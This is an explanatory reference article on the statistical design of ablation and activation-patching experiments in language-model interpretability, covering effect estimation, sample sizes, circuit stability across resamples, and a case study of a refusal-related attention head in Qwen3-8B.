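# Statistical design of ablation and patching experiments in neural network interpretability

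## What an ablation or patching experiment estimates

In an ablation or patching experiment, the experimenter overwrites the output of one part inside a trained neural network, leaves the rest of the network alone, and measures how much the network's final output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, use these experiments to find which parts a behaviour depends on.

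Most of this work concerns language models. A language model takes a text, called the prompt, as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities. An experimenter can intervene on components inside the model: attention heads, which move information between token positions; MLP layers, which transform the information at each position separately; and edges, the connections through which one component feeds another. On a given prompt, each component produces a list of numbers called its activation, and an ablation or patch replaces that list.

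One prompt gives one measurement, but people usually draw broader claims from these experiments, such as that a certain head matters for refusing harmful requests. Those claims rest on an average over a chosen set of prompts, so it helps to define exactly what is being averaged before asking how many prompts are needed.

### One matched pair

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the method with a matched pair of prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They differ only in the landmark, and the correct next words are "Paris" and "Rome". A convenient output measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If a component raises both logits equally, for example by making place names in general more likely, its effect cancels out.

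Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt. The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt and saves the activation of one attention head, then runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again with the saved activation in place of the head's own. Every later part of the network computes from the altered value. If the logit difference is then 2.5, the patch has lowered it by 1.5. This drop is the per-item effect, the change in the output measure that the intervention causes on one item, which here is the pair of prompts.

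The same pair also works in the other direction. Zhang and Nanda insert the head's Eiffel Tower activation into the Colosseum run and measure how much of the "Paris" answer comes back. They call the Eiffel Tower prompt clean and the Colosseum prompt corrupted, and they scale the result so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

With a patched value of −1.6 this gives (−1.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.2, so the head restores a fifth of the gap.

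### Removing a behaviour and restoring it

Removing a component's normal activation and restoring it test different things, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating them as mirror images. Removal, which they call noising, tests necessity by measuring how much of the behaviour disappears when the component no longer carries its normal activation. Restoration, or denoising, tests sufficiency by measuring how much of the behaviour appears when the normal activation is put into a run that lacks it.

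Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show how noising and denoising can give different results. In the first, a component needs input from two heads. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising only one head doesn't restore the behaviour, because the other still carries corrupted information. In the second circuit, input from either head is enough, so denoising identifies both heads, while noising just one has no effect. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. When certain heads are ablated, backup heads compensate, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they recover about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Noising can therefore substantially underestimate what a head contributes when the model runs normally.

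Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a dataset, so neither needs a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network. Resample ablation replaces the activation with its value from a run on another prompt, which makes it the same operation as a noising patch.

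The replacement value determines which information the intervention destroys. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them identifies components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. A component that only signals that the answer is a country should have much the same activation on both prompts, so patching leaves that signal intact, whereas zero ablation would remove it and make the output worse.

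### From single effects to a mean

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the per-item effect of a component e as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

where x is the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one, M(x) the component's activation on x, and Y the output measure. This is the patched run minus the clean run, so damage comes out negative; subtracting the other way round, as below, makes a loss positive. For one pair the effect is a plain fact that the experimenter can compute exactly. Across pairs it varies, and Méloux and colleagues treat it as a random variable whose mean over a whole population of pairs is the quantity that researchers want. Nobody can run the whole population. The average over n items serves as an estimate of that mean.

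Take eight matched pairs, with invented values for the logit difference:

| Item | Normal run | Component replaced | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.2 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The losses add up to 8.0, so the mean effect is 1.0. The standard deviation, s, measures how far single items lie from that mean. The squared distances add up to 4.00; dividing by n − 1 = 7 and taking the square root gives s = 0.76. Dividing s by the absolute value of the mean gives the coefficient of variation, which is also 0.76 here. Méloux and colleagues found values around 0.5 for edges in GPT-2 small, a much-studied early language model.

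The standard error, s/√n = 0.76/√8 = 0.27, measures the uncertainty of the mean, while s measures the spread of the items. Adding items leaves s roughly unchanged but shrinks the standard error, and halving it takes four times as many items. A 95 per cent confidence interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 0.48 to 1.52. If the experimenter repeatedly drew fresh samples and built an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the population mean. The multiplier 1.96 assumes a large sample. For eight items, Student's t distribution gives 2.36 instead, which widens the interval to 0.37 to 1.63.

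The bootstrap gives a similar answer by resampling. The experimenter draws eight losses from the table with replacement, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and takes their mean. One draw might be 0.9, 0.9, 2.1, 0.3, 1.2, 1.7, 1.7 and 0.6, with a mean of 1.18. After thousands of draws, the standard deviation of these means settles at 0.25. This is slightly below 0.27 because the bootstrap in effect divides by n, while the formula for s divides by n − 1. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple mean over many questions and reserves it for complicated estimators.

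A circuit is a subset of components and edges said to produce a behaviour. Researchers usually find one by averaging the per-item effects for every edge and then keeping a selection. This estimate is a set, so the standard error formula s/√n does not apply to it. Méloux and colleagues instead redraw the prompts 100 times, repeat the entire search on each redrawn dataset, and compare the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical circuits. If one search returns edges a, b, c, d and another returns b, c, d, e, f, the circuits share three edges out of six and the index is 0.5.

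### What counts as another item

The table holds sixteen measurements but only eight items, because each normal run is paired with a patched run on the same prompt. The normal runs range from 1.2 to 6.3 because the model's confidence varies between answers, and the patched runs range almost as widely. Subtracting within each item removes whatever the two runs have in common. Treating the runs as two separate groups of eight would give a standard error of 0.81 instead of 0.27, and an interval from −0.58 to 2.58, which includes zero. Matching the paired precision would then require about nine times as many prompts in each group. Miller gives the general rule that, when two models answer the same questions, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of their scores.

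Repeated runs add nothing when the output measure comes straight from the logits. A second run of item 4 returns 6.3 and 4.2 again. If the experimenter ran all eight items ten times over and entered eighty losses into the formula, the standard error would appear to drop from 0.27 to 0.08, with no new information behind it. Miller's decomposition shows why. With K runs on each of n items, the variance of the average is

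(variance between items + variance between runs of one item / K) / n

For a logit measure the variance between runs is zero, K drops out, and only n remains.

Repeats help when the measure depends on text that the model generates by random sampling, such as whether an answer counts as a refusal. In Miller's worked example, with yes-or-no scores and question difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The gain can be larger in practice. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that noise from sampling answers usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. Switching sampling off instead, so that the model always takes its top-scoring token, can increase the variance between items. Miller calculates that in a true-or-false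 test this variance can triple, from 1/12 to 1/4, because every intermediate probability is rounded to 0 or 1.

A prompt of 200 tokens has up to 200 positions at which to measure an effect. The values differ, but they tend to be correlated because they share a topic and wording, so it is safest to average them and count the prompt once. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for correlation between questions about the same passage. Prompts built from one template can be correlated in the same way.

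### Whether a deterministic model needs error bars

If a rerun gives the same numbers, a reader may reasonably ask what an interval is for. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports none. It tests methods for repairing jailbreak failures, in which a prompt gets a model to give harmful help it should refuse. The paper describes the repairs as activation patching, but the four methods it tests are forms of steering, which adds a vector to the activations instead of swapping in activations from another prompt. For each model, the benchmark takes 50 confirmed failures and generates 29 neighbours for each: 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless prompts with similar wording or structure. The correction score is the share of harmful prompts that the repaired model refuses, and the preservation score is the share of harmless prompts that it does not refuse.

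Because the failures, the neighbours and the automatic scorer stay fixed, and the model always outputs its top-scoring token, Canesse and colleagues report no error bars. They describe the results as "exact scores on this evaluation set", like accuracy on a fixed benchmark. They argue that the variation that matters for their claims is between models, methods and kinds of neighbour, and they report all of it.

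Wang takes the other side with a small example. Out of 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and each model always gives the same answer to a given question. B's lead on these 100 questions is certain. But if A has an even chance of being right on a question drawn at random, its score on a fresh set of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that B would lead on another set. Miller also assumes that the questions come from a much larger, unseen pool. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) traces the point to the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Suppose an experimenter tests people on some nouns and some verbs to show that they handle nouns better. Another experimenter using other words may get a different result, and a test that treats the word list as fixed does not account for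 that possibility.

*Can We Count on LLMs?* defines a fixed effect as one whose particular choice does not affect the generality of the claim. The two camps differ on this point, and both calculations are correct for their respective quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes these quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In the eight-item example, the mean loss is 1.0 with no sampling error for those eight prompts, and 1.0 with a standard error of 0.27 for prompts of that type.

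PatchBench supports both kinds of claim. Canesse and colleagues mainly claim that a repair can correct harmful prompts and still cause severe damage on harmless ones. A fixed set is enough to show this, because one clear case proves it. On the model Gemma 4B, the steering method AST cut the preservation score from 98.8 to 28.4. Even if we treat the 50 failures as a random sample, the standard error of that drop is at most about 8 points (a bound calculated for this reference from the paper's reported means).

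The ranking of two methods on a single model can change with the choice of neighbours. On Qwen 3B, AST beat a rival method, AlphaSteer, by 95.6 to 92.5 in correction. When Canesse and colleagues had a different language model write the neighbours, AlphaSteer led by 93.3 to 90.9. They call such differences marginal, and the ranking averaged over all four models stayed the same. But AlphaSteer's correction score on Mistral 7B rose from 73.2 to 82.6. This check replaced only the neighbours and kept the same 50 source failures, so it doesn't measure how far the scores would move with 50 others.

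### What to settle before choosing n

The 95% confidence interval for the mean effect has a half-width of 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the effect across n items. Anyone who knows s and the precision they want can solve for n. Both s and the mean effect depend on the component, the population of items, the replacement value and the output measure.

The population is the set of prompts that the claim covers, and the sample has to come from it. Selection narrows that population, as in PatchBench, where Canesse and colleagues ranked each model's candidate failures by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 by hand and kept the 50 most significant. Even a narrow interval computed from those 50 would not extend to milder failures.

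The choice of replacement value can change the estimate by more than any plausible sampling error. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the prompts either by swapping the subject for a similar one, as in the Eiffel Tower pair, or by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the subject. The peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Using more prompts would not remove this difference, because the two methods estimate different means. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects, arguing that noise can push the model into states that do not arise on ordinary text, though they call their evidence for this tentative.

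Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Per-item effects on probability therefore vary with the model's starting confidence, even when the component does the same thing on every item. They generally prefer the logit difference, but caution that a patch that damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so look like a recovery. Accuracy is an even coarser measure. In the table above, removing the component lowers the logit difference by 1.0 on average, but the patched value stays above zero on all eight items, so the model still ranks the right answer above the wrong one. If each item is scored only by which answer ranks higher, all eight per-item effects are zero, and so is their standard error.

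## How many prompts one effect needs: edges in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, and 32,491 edges connect them to one another and to the model's input and output. Méloux and colleagues patched the edges one at a time and recorded each edge's effect on each item. Their measurements show how much an edge's effect varies from item to item.

### How much an edge's effect varies

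The measurements cover two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads text such as "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to" and should continue with "Sara". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Lisa" with a different name. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" and should continue with a two-digit number above 42. The corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the starting year to 01.

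Méloux and colleagues don't make clear which task their main result covers. They name IOI in the running text but Greater-Than in the caption of the main plot. They show a similar plot for IOI in an appendix, and they say in their limitations section that exact patching covered both tasks. The main plot probably shows Greater-Than, with much the same result for IOI.

With exact patching, an edge's effect often has a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.5. If such an edge has a mean effect of 1.0 and its effects follow a bell curve, about two thirds of items show an effect between 0.5 and 1.5.

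Exact patching takes a lot of computation because each edge needs its own run on each item. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is an approximation that needs less. It multiplies the change in an activation between the clean and corrupted prompts by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure responds to a small change in that activation. This scores all the edges at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass per item. The scores are noisier than those from exact patching, and Méloux and colleagues found that their standard deviation often exceeded their mean, giving a CV above 1.

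### From the CV to a sample size

Dividing the half-width of the 95 per cent interval, 1.96 × s/√n, by the absolute value of the mean gives a relative half-width, h, and turns s into the CV:

h = 1.96 × CV/√n

Solving for n gives

n = (1.96 × CV/h)²

Estimating an effect to within 10 per cent at a CV of 0.5 requires (1.96 × 0.5/0.1)² = 96.04 items, which rounds up to 97. The table gives other cases, all calculated for this reference. The last column gives the number of items needed to establish only the sign.

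| CV | Within 20% | Within 10% | Within 5% | Sign only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 97 | 385 | 5 |
| 1 | 97 | 385 | 1,537 | 10 |
| 3 | 865 | 3,458 | 13,830 | 73 |

Doubling the CV quadruples the number of items needed, as does halving the interval's width. The first three columns use the large-sample multiplier 1.96, and using Student's t distribution instead would add about two items to each entry. The row for a CV of 3 describes a weak or inconsistent edge. If its effects are normally distributed, about 37 per cent of them have the opposite sign to the mean.

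EAP can still take less compute than exact patching, even though its higher CV requires more items. Exact patching of all 32,491 edges on 97 items takes about 3.15 million patched runs, whereas EAP on 385 items takes 1,155 passes. But those 385 items only give a precise estimate of the average EAP score. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP scores also tend to have a smaller mean than the exact effects, and adding items doesn't correct that.

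An absolute target makes more sense than a relative one for edges whose mean effect is close to zero. An edge with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a CV of 50, so estimating its effect to within 10 per cent would take 960,400 items. Estimating it to within 0.1 in absolute terms takes only 97, which is enough to show that the edge matters little on average if the important edges have effects around 1.

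The CV usually has to come from a small pilot experiment, so the estimate is imprecise. With 20 pilot items and a true CV of 0.5, the calculated n has a standard error of roughly 40 per cent (assuming bell-shaped effects), so the formula could easily give a value from 60 to 135 instead of 97. Planning for the upper part of that range is safer.

The formula also covers only one edge at a time. If an experimenter builds a 95 per cent interval for each of the 32,491 edges, about 1,600 of the intervals will miss the true mean. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5 per cent error rate among all the edges, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 4.8 and the sample size from 97 to about 580.

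### Establishing only the sign

Many claims need much less precision. To say that an edge supports the right answer on average, an experimenter only has to show that its mean effect is above zero. The "sign only" column gives the number of items needed for at least an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, that the interval excludes zero. The calculation uses Student's t distribution.

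Five prompts are enough at a CV of 0.5 because the mean effect is two standard deviations from zero. This assumes the prompts are independent draws from the population, which prompts built from one template may not be.

A sample of five items gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. With a CV of 0.5, the 95 per cent interval extends about 62 per cent of the mean in either direction. An edge with a true effect of 1.0 would typically get an interval from about 0.4 to 1.6, which is too wide to rank it against an edge with an effect of 0.9.

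### Why ranking edges costs more

Averaging over many items removes much of the noise in an EAP score. With a CV of 1 and 1,000 items, the standard error is only 3.2 per cent of the mean. Méloux and colleagues argue that a score with a CV above 1 has more noise than signal, which makes it hard to find stable circuits from a finite sample. The noise does exceed the signal for a single item, but much less noise remains in the average. Circuit discovery is still harder than the small standard error suggests because it has to rank the edges, and the gap between two effects can be much smaller than either effect.

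Suppose two edges have mean effects of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the difference between them on one item is

s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

where r is the correlation between the two effects across items. If they are uncorrelated, the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The number of items that gives 80 per cent power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance/gap²

where 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of detecting the difference from 50 to 80 per cent. With a gap of 0.1, this gives 7.84 × 0.5/0.01 = 392 items.

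If the effects have a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to 0.1 and 79 items are enough, provided the experimenter measures both edges on the same items. This could happen if both edges have larger effects on items where the model is more confident. Ranking the edges takes more items when the correlation is negative, as it could be if one edge tends to carry the signal on items where the other doesn't. At a correlation of −0.5, it takes 588 items. Both correlations are assumed for illustration.

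The gaps that matter most for a circuit are between edges near the cut-off for inclusion, and these can be even narrower. If two edges have means of 0.50 and 0.49, each with a CV of 0.5, and the correlation is again 0.8, separating them with 80 per cent power takes about 1,960 items. With 100 items, the weaker edge has a 26 per cent chance of getting the higher average, and with 1,000 items the chance is still about 2 per cent. A circuit search may involve many such near-ties.

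### How stable the resulting circuits are

Méloux and colleagues used EAP-IG to see how this uncertainty affects whole circuits. EAP-IG refines EAP by averaging gradients taken at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their search starts with the 30 edges with the largest average scores in absolute value, then adds edges, up to 2,000, until the selection contains a path from the model's input to its output.

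They ran the search on GPT-2 small and on two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of which was trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.2-1B is a newer and larger model from Meta. They added a third task, subject-verb agreement (SVA), in which the model reads a phrase such as "The workers" and should continue with a verb in the matching form. For each task and model, they repeated the search on bootstrap samples, on newly generated datasets and, except for SVA, on paraphrased prompts. The table shows the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits.

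| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SVA, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| SVA, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| SVA, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
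| Reported mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The reported means don't all cover the same cases. Over the five rows that have all three measurements, the means are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80 (calculated for this reference).

The missing rows matter more for circuit error, the share of items on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. Méloux and colleagues report a mean error of 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases, but on the five shared rows the errors are nearly equal, at 0.16 and 0.15. Most of the apparent advantage of paraphrasing comes from leaving out SVA, where the Llama circuits' predictions differ from the model's on about three quarters of items.

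The low bootstrap scores show real instability, but the gap between the bootstrap and new-dataset columns isn't good evidence about its cause. Méloux and colleagues conclude from it that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to shifts in the prompts. But a newly generated dataset contains sampling noise too, so at the same size it shouldn't produce more stable circuits than resampling does. The errors suggest that something else changed, since for Llama on IOI the bootstrap circuits have an error of 0.66, against 0.15 for the new datasets. The IOI experiments use both a ready-made dataset and a program that generates prompts, so the two columns may rest on different prompts or on datasets of different sizes.

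### Testing the 0.8 bar

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, though they stress that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. The 100 refers to the number of times the experimenter redraws the data. Redrawing a dataset of 30 prompts 1,000 times estimates the mean Jaccard index more precisely, but the circuits still rest on 30 prompts.

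How strict the bar is depends on the size of the circuit. If two circuits have k edges each and share m of them, their Jaccard index is

m/(2k − m)

Two 7-edge circuits that share 6 edges score 6/8 = 0.75, so one swapped edge puts the pair below the bar. Two 10-edge circuits that differ by one edge score 0.82 and pass. Pairs of 20-edge circuits can pass with up to two swaps, and pairs of 200-edge circuits with up to 22. Because the bar applies to the mean over all pairs, a set of 7-edge circuits could still pass if more than a fifth of the pairs were identical and the rest differed by one edge.

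Circuits this small are common in the paper. Méloux and colleagues compared seven search settings and found IOI circuits of 3 to 12 edges in Llama Instruct, four of them with 6 or 7 edges. On SVA, most settings returned a single edge for GPT-2 small. Because the search requires a path from input to output, that edge must connect the two directly, bypassing every head and MLP layer. Of the eight rows, only SVA on GPT-2 small scores above 0.8 under the bootstrap. Its score of 1.00 probably reflects how little there was to vary, and without it the bootstrap mean falls to 0.50.

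Small circuit size doesn't justify dismissing the other low scores, though. The standard EAP-IG setting gives about 20 edges for GPT-2 small on IOI, so an index of 0.67 means that two circuits share about 16 edges. The same setting gives 7 edges for Llama, where an index of 0.39 means that two circuits share about 4 edges and differ in much of their structure, whatever threshold one prefers.

Bootstrap circuits score lower on the index when compared with one another than when compared with the circuit from the full dataset. Suppose the full data give a 7-edge circuit, and two resamples each replace a different edge with a new one. Each resampled circuit scores 0.75 against the original, but the two share only 5 of their 9 distinct edges, so they score 0.56 against each other. Anyone assessing how far to trust the published circuit should report both comparisons.

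The bootstrap also leaves some items out of each resample, but this alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 0.790 to 0.561. In n draws with replacement, the chance of never drawing a given item is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37 per cent, so a resample of 100 items contains only about 63 distinct ones. An average over such a resample estimates the population mean about as precisely as an average over 50 fresh items. But two resamples of the same dataset share half of that error variance, which cancels when we compare them. The variance of the difference between their averages is about 2s²/n, the same as for two fresh datasets of n items, so resampling is about as harsh a test of an average as fresh data would be. The match is only approximate for circuits, because choosing the top edges is not the same as taking an average.

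At the other extreme, it is far too easy for two circuits to overlap more than chance predicts. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives the expected overlap between two random circuits of k edges in a model with E edges as k/(2E − k), which is 0.003 for 200 edges in GPT-2 small.

A circuit that meets the threshold may still depend on choices other than the prompts. Mahale searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, such as the scoring method, the type of ablation and the sample of prompts. Every option came from published code. Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of these circuits was 0.04, and only 1 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since the circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. A 10-edge circuit contained in a 200-edge circuit scores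 only 0.05.

Mahale therefore also converted each circuit into a standard statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread. Two combinations of settings gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. Holding the sample of prompts fixed barely lowered this rate, to 73.1 per cent, while holding the evaluation metric fixed lowered it to 59.4 per cent. The study covers one model and one task, and the statements are too coarse to reflect a few swapped edges. But if changing the metric can move the answer from early layers to late ones, adding prompts won't settle where the behaviour comes from.

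Méloux and colleagues saw similar sensitivity in a smaller comparison. For Llama Instruct on Greater-Than, they combined the scores by their median instead of their sum and patched from the corrupted prompt instead of inserting an average. The resulting circuit had an index of only 0.086 against the original. They recommend reporting how the circuit changes with such settings alongside the bootstrap result.

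### Making circuits more stable

Collecting more items is the most direct remedy when the instability comes from sampling. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of vision transformers (networks that process images), found that the overlap between repeated searches rose consistently with dataset size. The ranking arithmetic predicts this, because larger samples can distinguish edges whose effects are closer in size.

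Another option is to repeat the search and keep only the edges that recur. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), between 27 and 79 per cent of edges appeared in only one or two of three searches on similar prompts, and the paper recommends keeping the edges found in at least two of three. If each search selects an edge with probability p, and the searches are independent, this rule keeps the edge with probability 3p² − 2p³. An edge with p = 0.9 is kept 97 per cent of the time and one with p = 0.1 is kept 3 per cent of the time, but one with p = 0.5 is kept half the time. The rule therefore gives more consistent results for edges that are usually selected or usually rejected, but not for those selected about half the time. For these borderline edges, publishing each edge's selection frequency is more informative.

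*Certified Circuits* (2026) reruns the search many times, deleting random items from the dataset each time, and keeps only components whose membership in the circuit provably stays the same under a set number of changes to the dataset. The resulting circuits are smaller because the method leaves unstable components undecided.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG moves the model's input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in equal steps and records the gradient at each step. It then scores an edge as

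total change in activation × average gradient

This gives every step the same weight, even if the activation changed much more in some steps than in others. The proposed alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step and sums the results.

A counterexample from Wu and colleagues shows the difference. Edge A's activation rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the gradients at these steps are 1, 0 and 1. Its real contribution to the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 0.67, and CEAP gives exactly this score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. Edge B's activation rises by 1 at every step with a gradient of 1/3, so its contribution is 1, and both methods score it correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although B contributes more. (The paper prints both EAP-IG scores three times too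 large, which doesn't affect their order.)

More items wouldn't correct an error like this, because it would recur on every item where the activations behave the same way. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks contributions correctly when the output is their sum. Transformers add the outputs of their components, but later layers transform the sum in nonlinear ways, so the proof doesn't guarantee a correct ranking in a transformer.

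To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues took about 10,000 items for each of the same three tasks and drew four subsets of 1,000. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on each subset, using GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models, with 200 steps between the corrupted and clean prompts. For each method, they compared the four circuits in pairs over a range of circuit sizes. They treated each template separately because different templates led to different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and the two methods needed about the same amount of computation.

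The evidence for greater stability is reasonably broad, covering four models and three tasks, but each comparison uses only four subsets. Their six pairwise scores aren't independent, because each subset appears in three of them. CEAP's circuits also weren't consistently better at reproducing the model's behaviour. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges for nearly all the SVA templates, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive.

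It is also unclear how much of the instability in the earlier bootstrap results CEAP would remove. Wu and colleagues didn't test the Llama models, which had the lowest overlaps, and they compared circuits at chosen sizes instead of stopping at the first path from input to output. Running CEAP on the same bootstrap samples as EAP-IG, with the same stopping rule, would measure this directly.

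## Measuring a one per cent effect: a refusal head in Qwen3-8B

For many edges in GPT-2 small, the mean effect is about twice its standard deviation, so a few prompts can establish its sign. Weaker effects need more prompts, and it can be unclear whether they reveal anything particular about the component. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026), a single-author preprint from April, reports one such weak effect.

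Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, refuses or deflects some questions about Chinese politics. Frank looks for the attention heads behind this behaviour and singles out one of the model's 1,152, L17.H17 (layer 17, head 17). Frank describes this head as a gate that detects the sensitive content and triggers later heads, called amplifiers, which push the output towards refusal. But replacing the head's activation closes only about 1 per cent of the measured gap between a sensitive question and a harmless one.

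With enough prompts, an experimenter can show that a 1 per cent effect isn't zero. To show that the effect is specific to this head, they also have to compare it with the effects of other heads, or of other disturbances of the same size.

### Necessity and sufficiency from loss

Frank uses matched pairs of prompts, such as the sensitive prompt "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and its control, "What happened at the Berlin Wall in 1989?". The output measure is the model's loss on a fixed text, its answer to the control prompt. The experimenter feeds this answer to the model token by token and averages the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each token. The loss is measured in nats, and a low loss means that the model assigns the answer a high probability.

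Let L(s) be the loss on this answer after the sensitive prompt and L(c) the loss after the control. The gap between the prompts and the two effects of a head are then

gap = L(s) − L(c)

necessity = L(s) − L(s, head from c)

sufficiency = L(c, head from s) − L(c)

where "head from c" means that the head takes the activation it has on the control prompt. Frank calls these swaps interchange.

Suppose the loss is 6.00 on the sensitive prompt and 1.00 on the control prompt, a gap of 5.00 (these values are invented). If inserting the head's control activation on the sensitive prompt lowers the loss to 5.94, the necessity is 0.06, or 1.2 per cent of the gap. If inserting its sensitive activation on the control prompt raises the loss to 1.02, the sufficiency is 0.02, or 0.4 per cent of the gap.

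To get a percentage for the whole sample, Frank divides the mean effect by the mean gap. He gives no reason, but it is probably because a pair with a gap close to zero can distort an average of the pairs' own percentages. If three pairs have gaps of 5, 5 and 0.05 nats and the effect is 0.05 nats on each, their percentages are 1, 1 and 100, which average 34. Dividing the mean effect by the mean gap gives 0.05/3.35, or 1.5 per cent. This method gives more weight to pairs with large gaps, so the result is the effect's share of the total gap, not its share on a typical pair. A bootstrap interval for it should resample whole pairs and recompute both means each time.

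The gap also reflects the change of subject between the two questions. An answer about the Berlin Wall is an unlikely reply to a question about Tiananmen Square, even from a model that would answer both questions freely. A head that carries only the subject of the question could therefore score above zero on both measures. Frank chose controls with a similar structure and seriousness, but accepts that some mismatch may remain. Running the test on pairs of harmless subjects, such as the Berlin Wall and the Suez Canal, would show how much of the 1 per cent comes from changing the subject alone.

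### From 24 pairs to 120

Frank first searched for the head on 24 prompt pairs and later ran a confirmation on 120, eight on each of 15 topics. The screen that takes the least compute, direct logit attribution, needs no intervention. Each head adds a vector to a running total, which the model converts into logits. Attribution measures how far a head's vector favours refusal words over the first word of the control answer, and how this differs between the two prompts of a pair.

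L17.H17 ranked 149th by attribution on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120. Under four slightly different definitions of the measure, its rank stayed between 277th and 314th. Additional pairs made the head look less important because attribution counts only what a head writes directly to the output. A gate that works through later heads can therefore score low however many pairs the experimenter uses.

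The next screen, directional intervention, removes the component of a head's output along a direction that separates sensitive prompts from controls. On the 24 pairs, it ranked L22.H7, one of the amplifiers, first and L17.H17 sixth.

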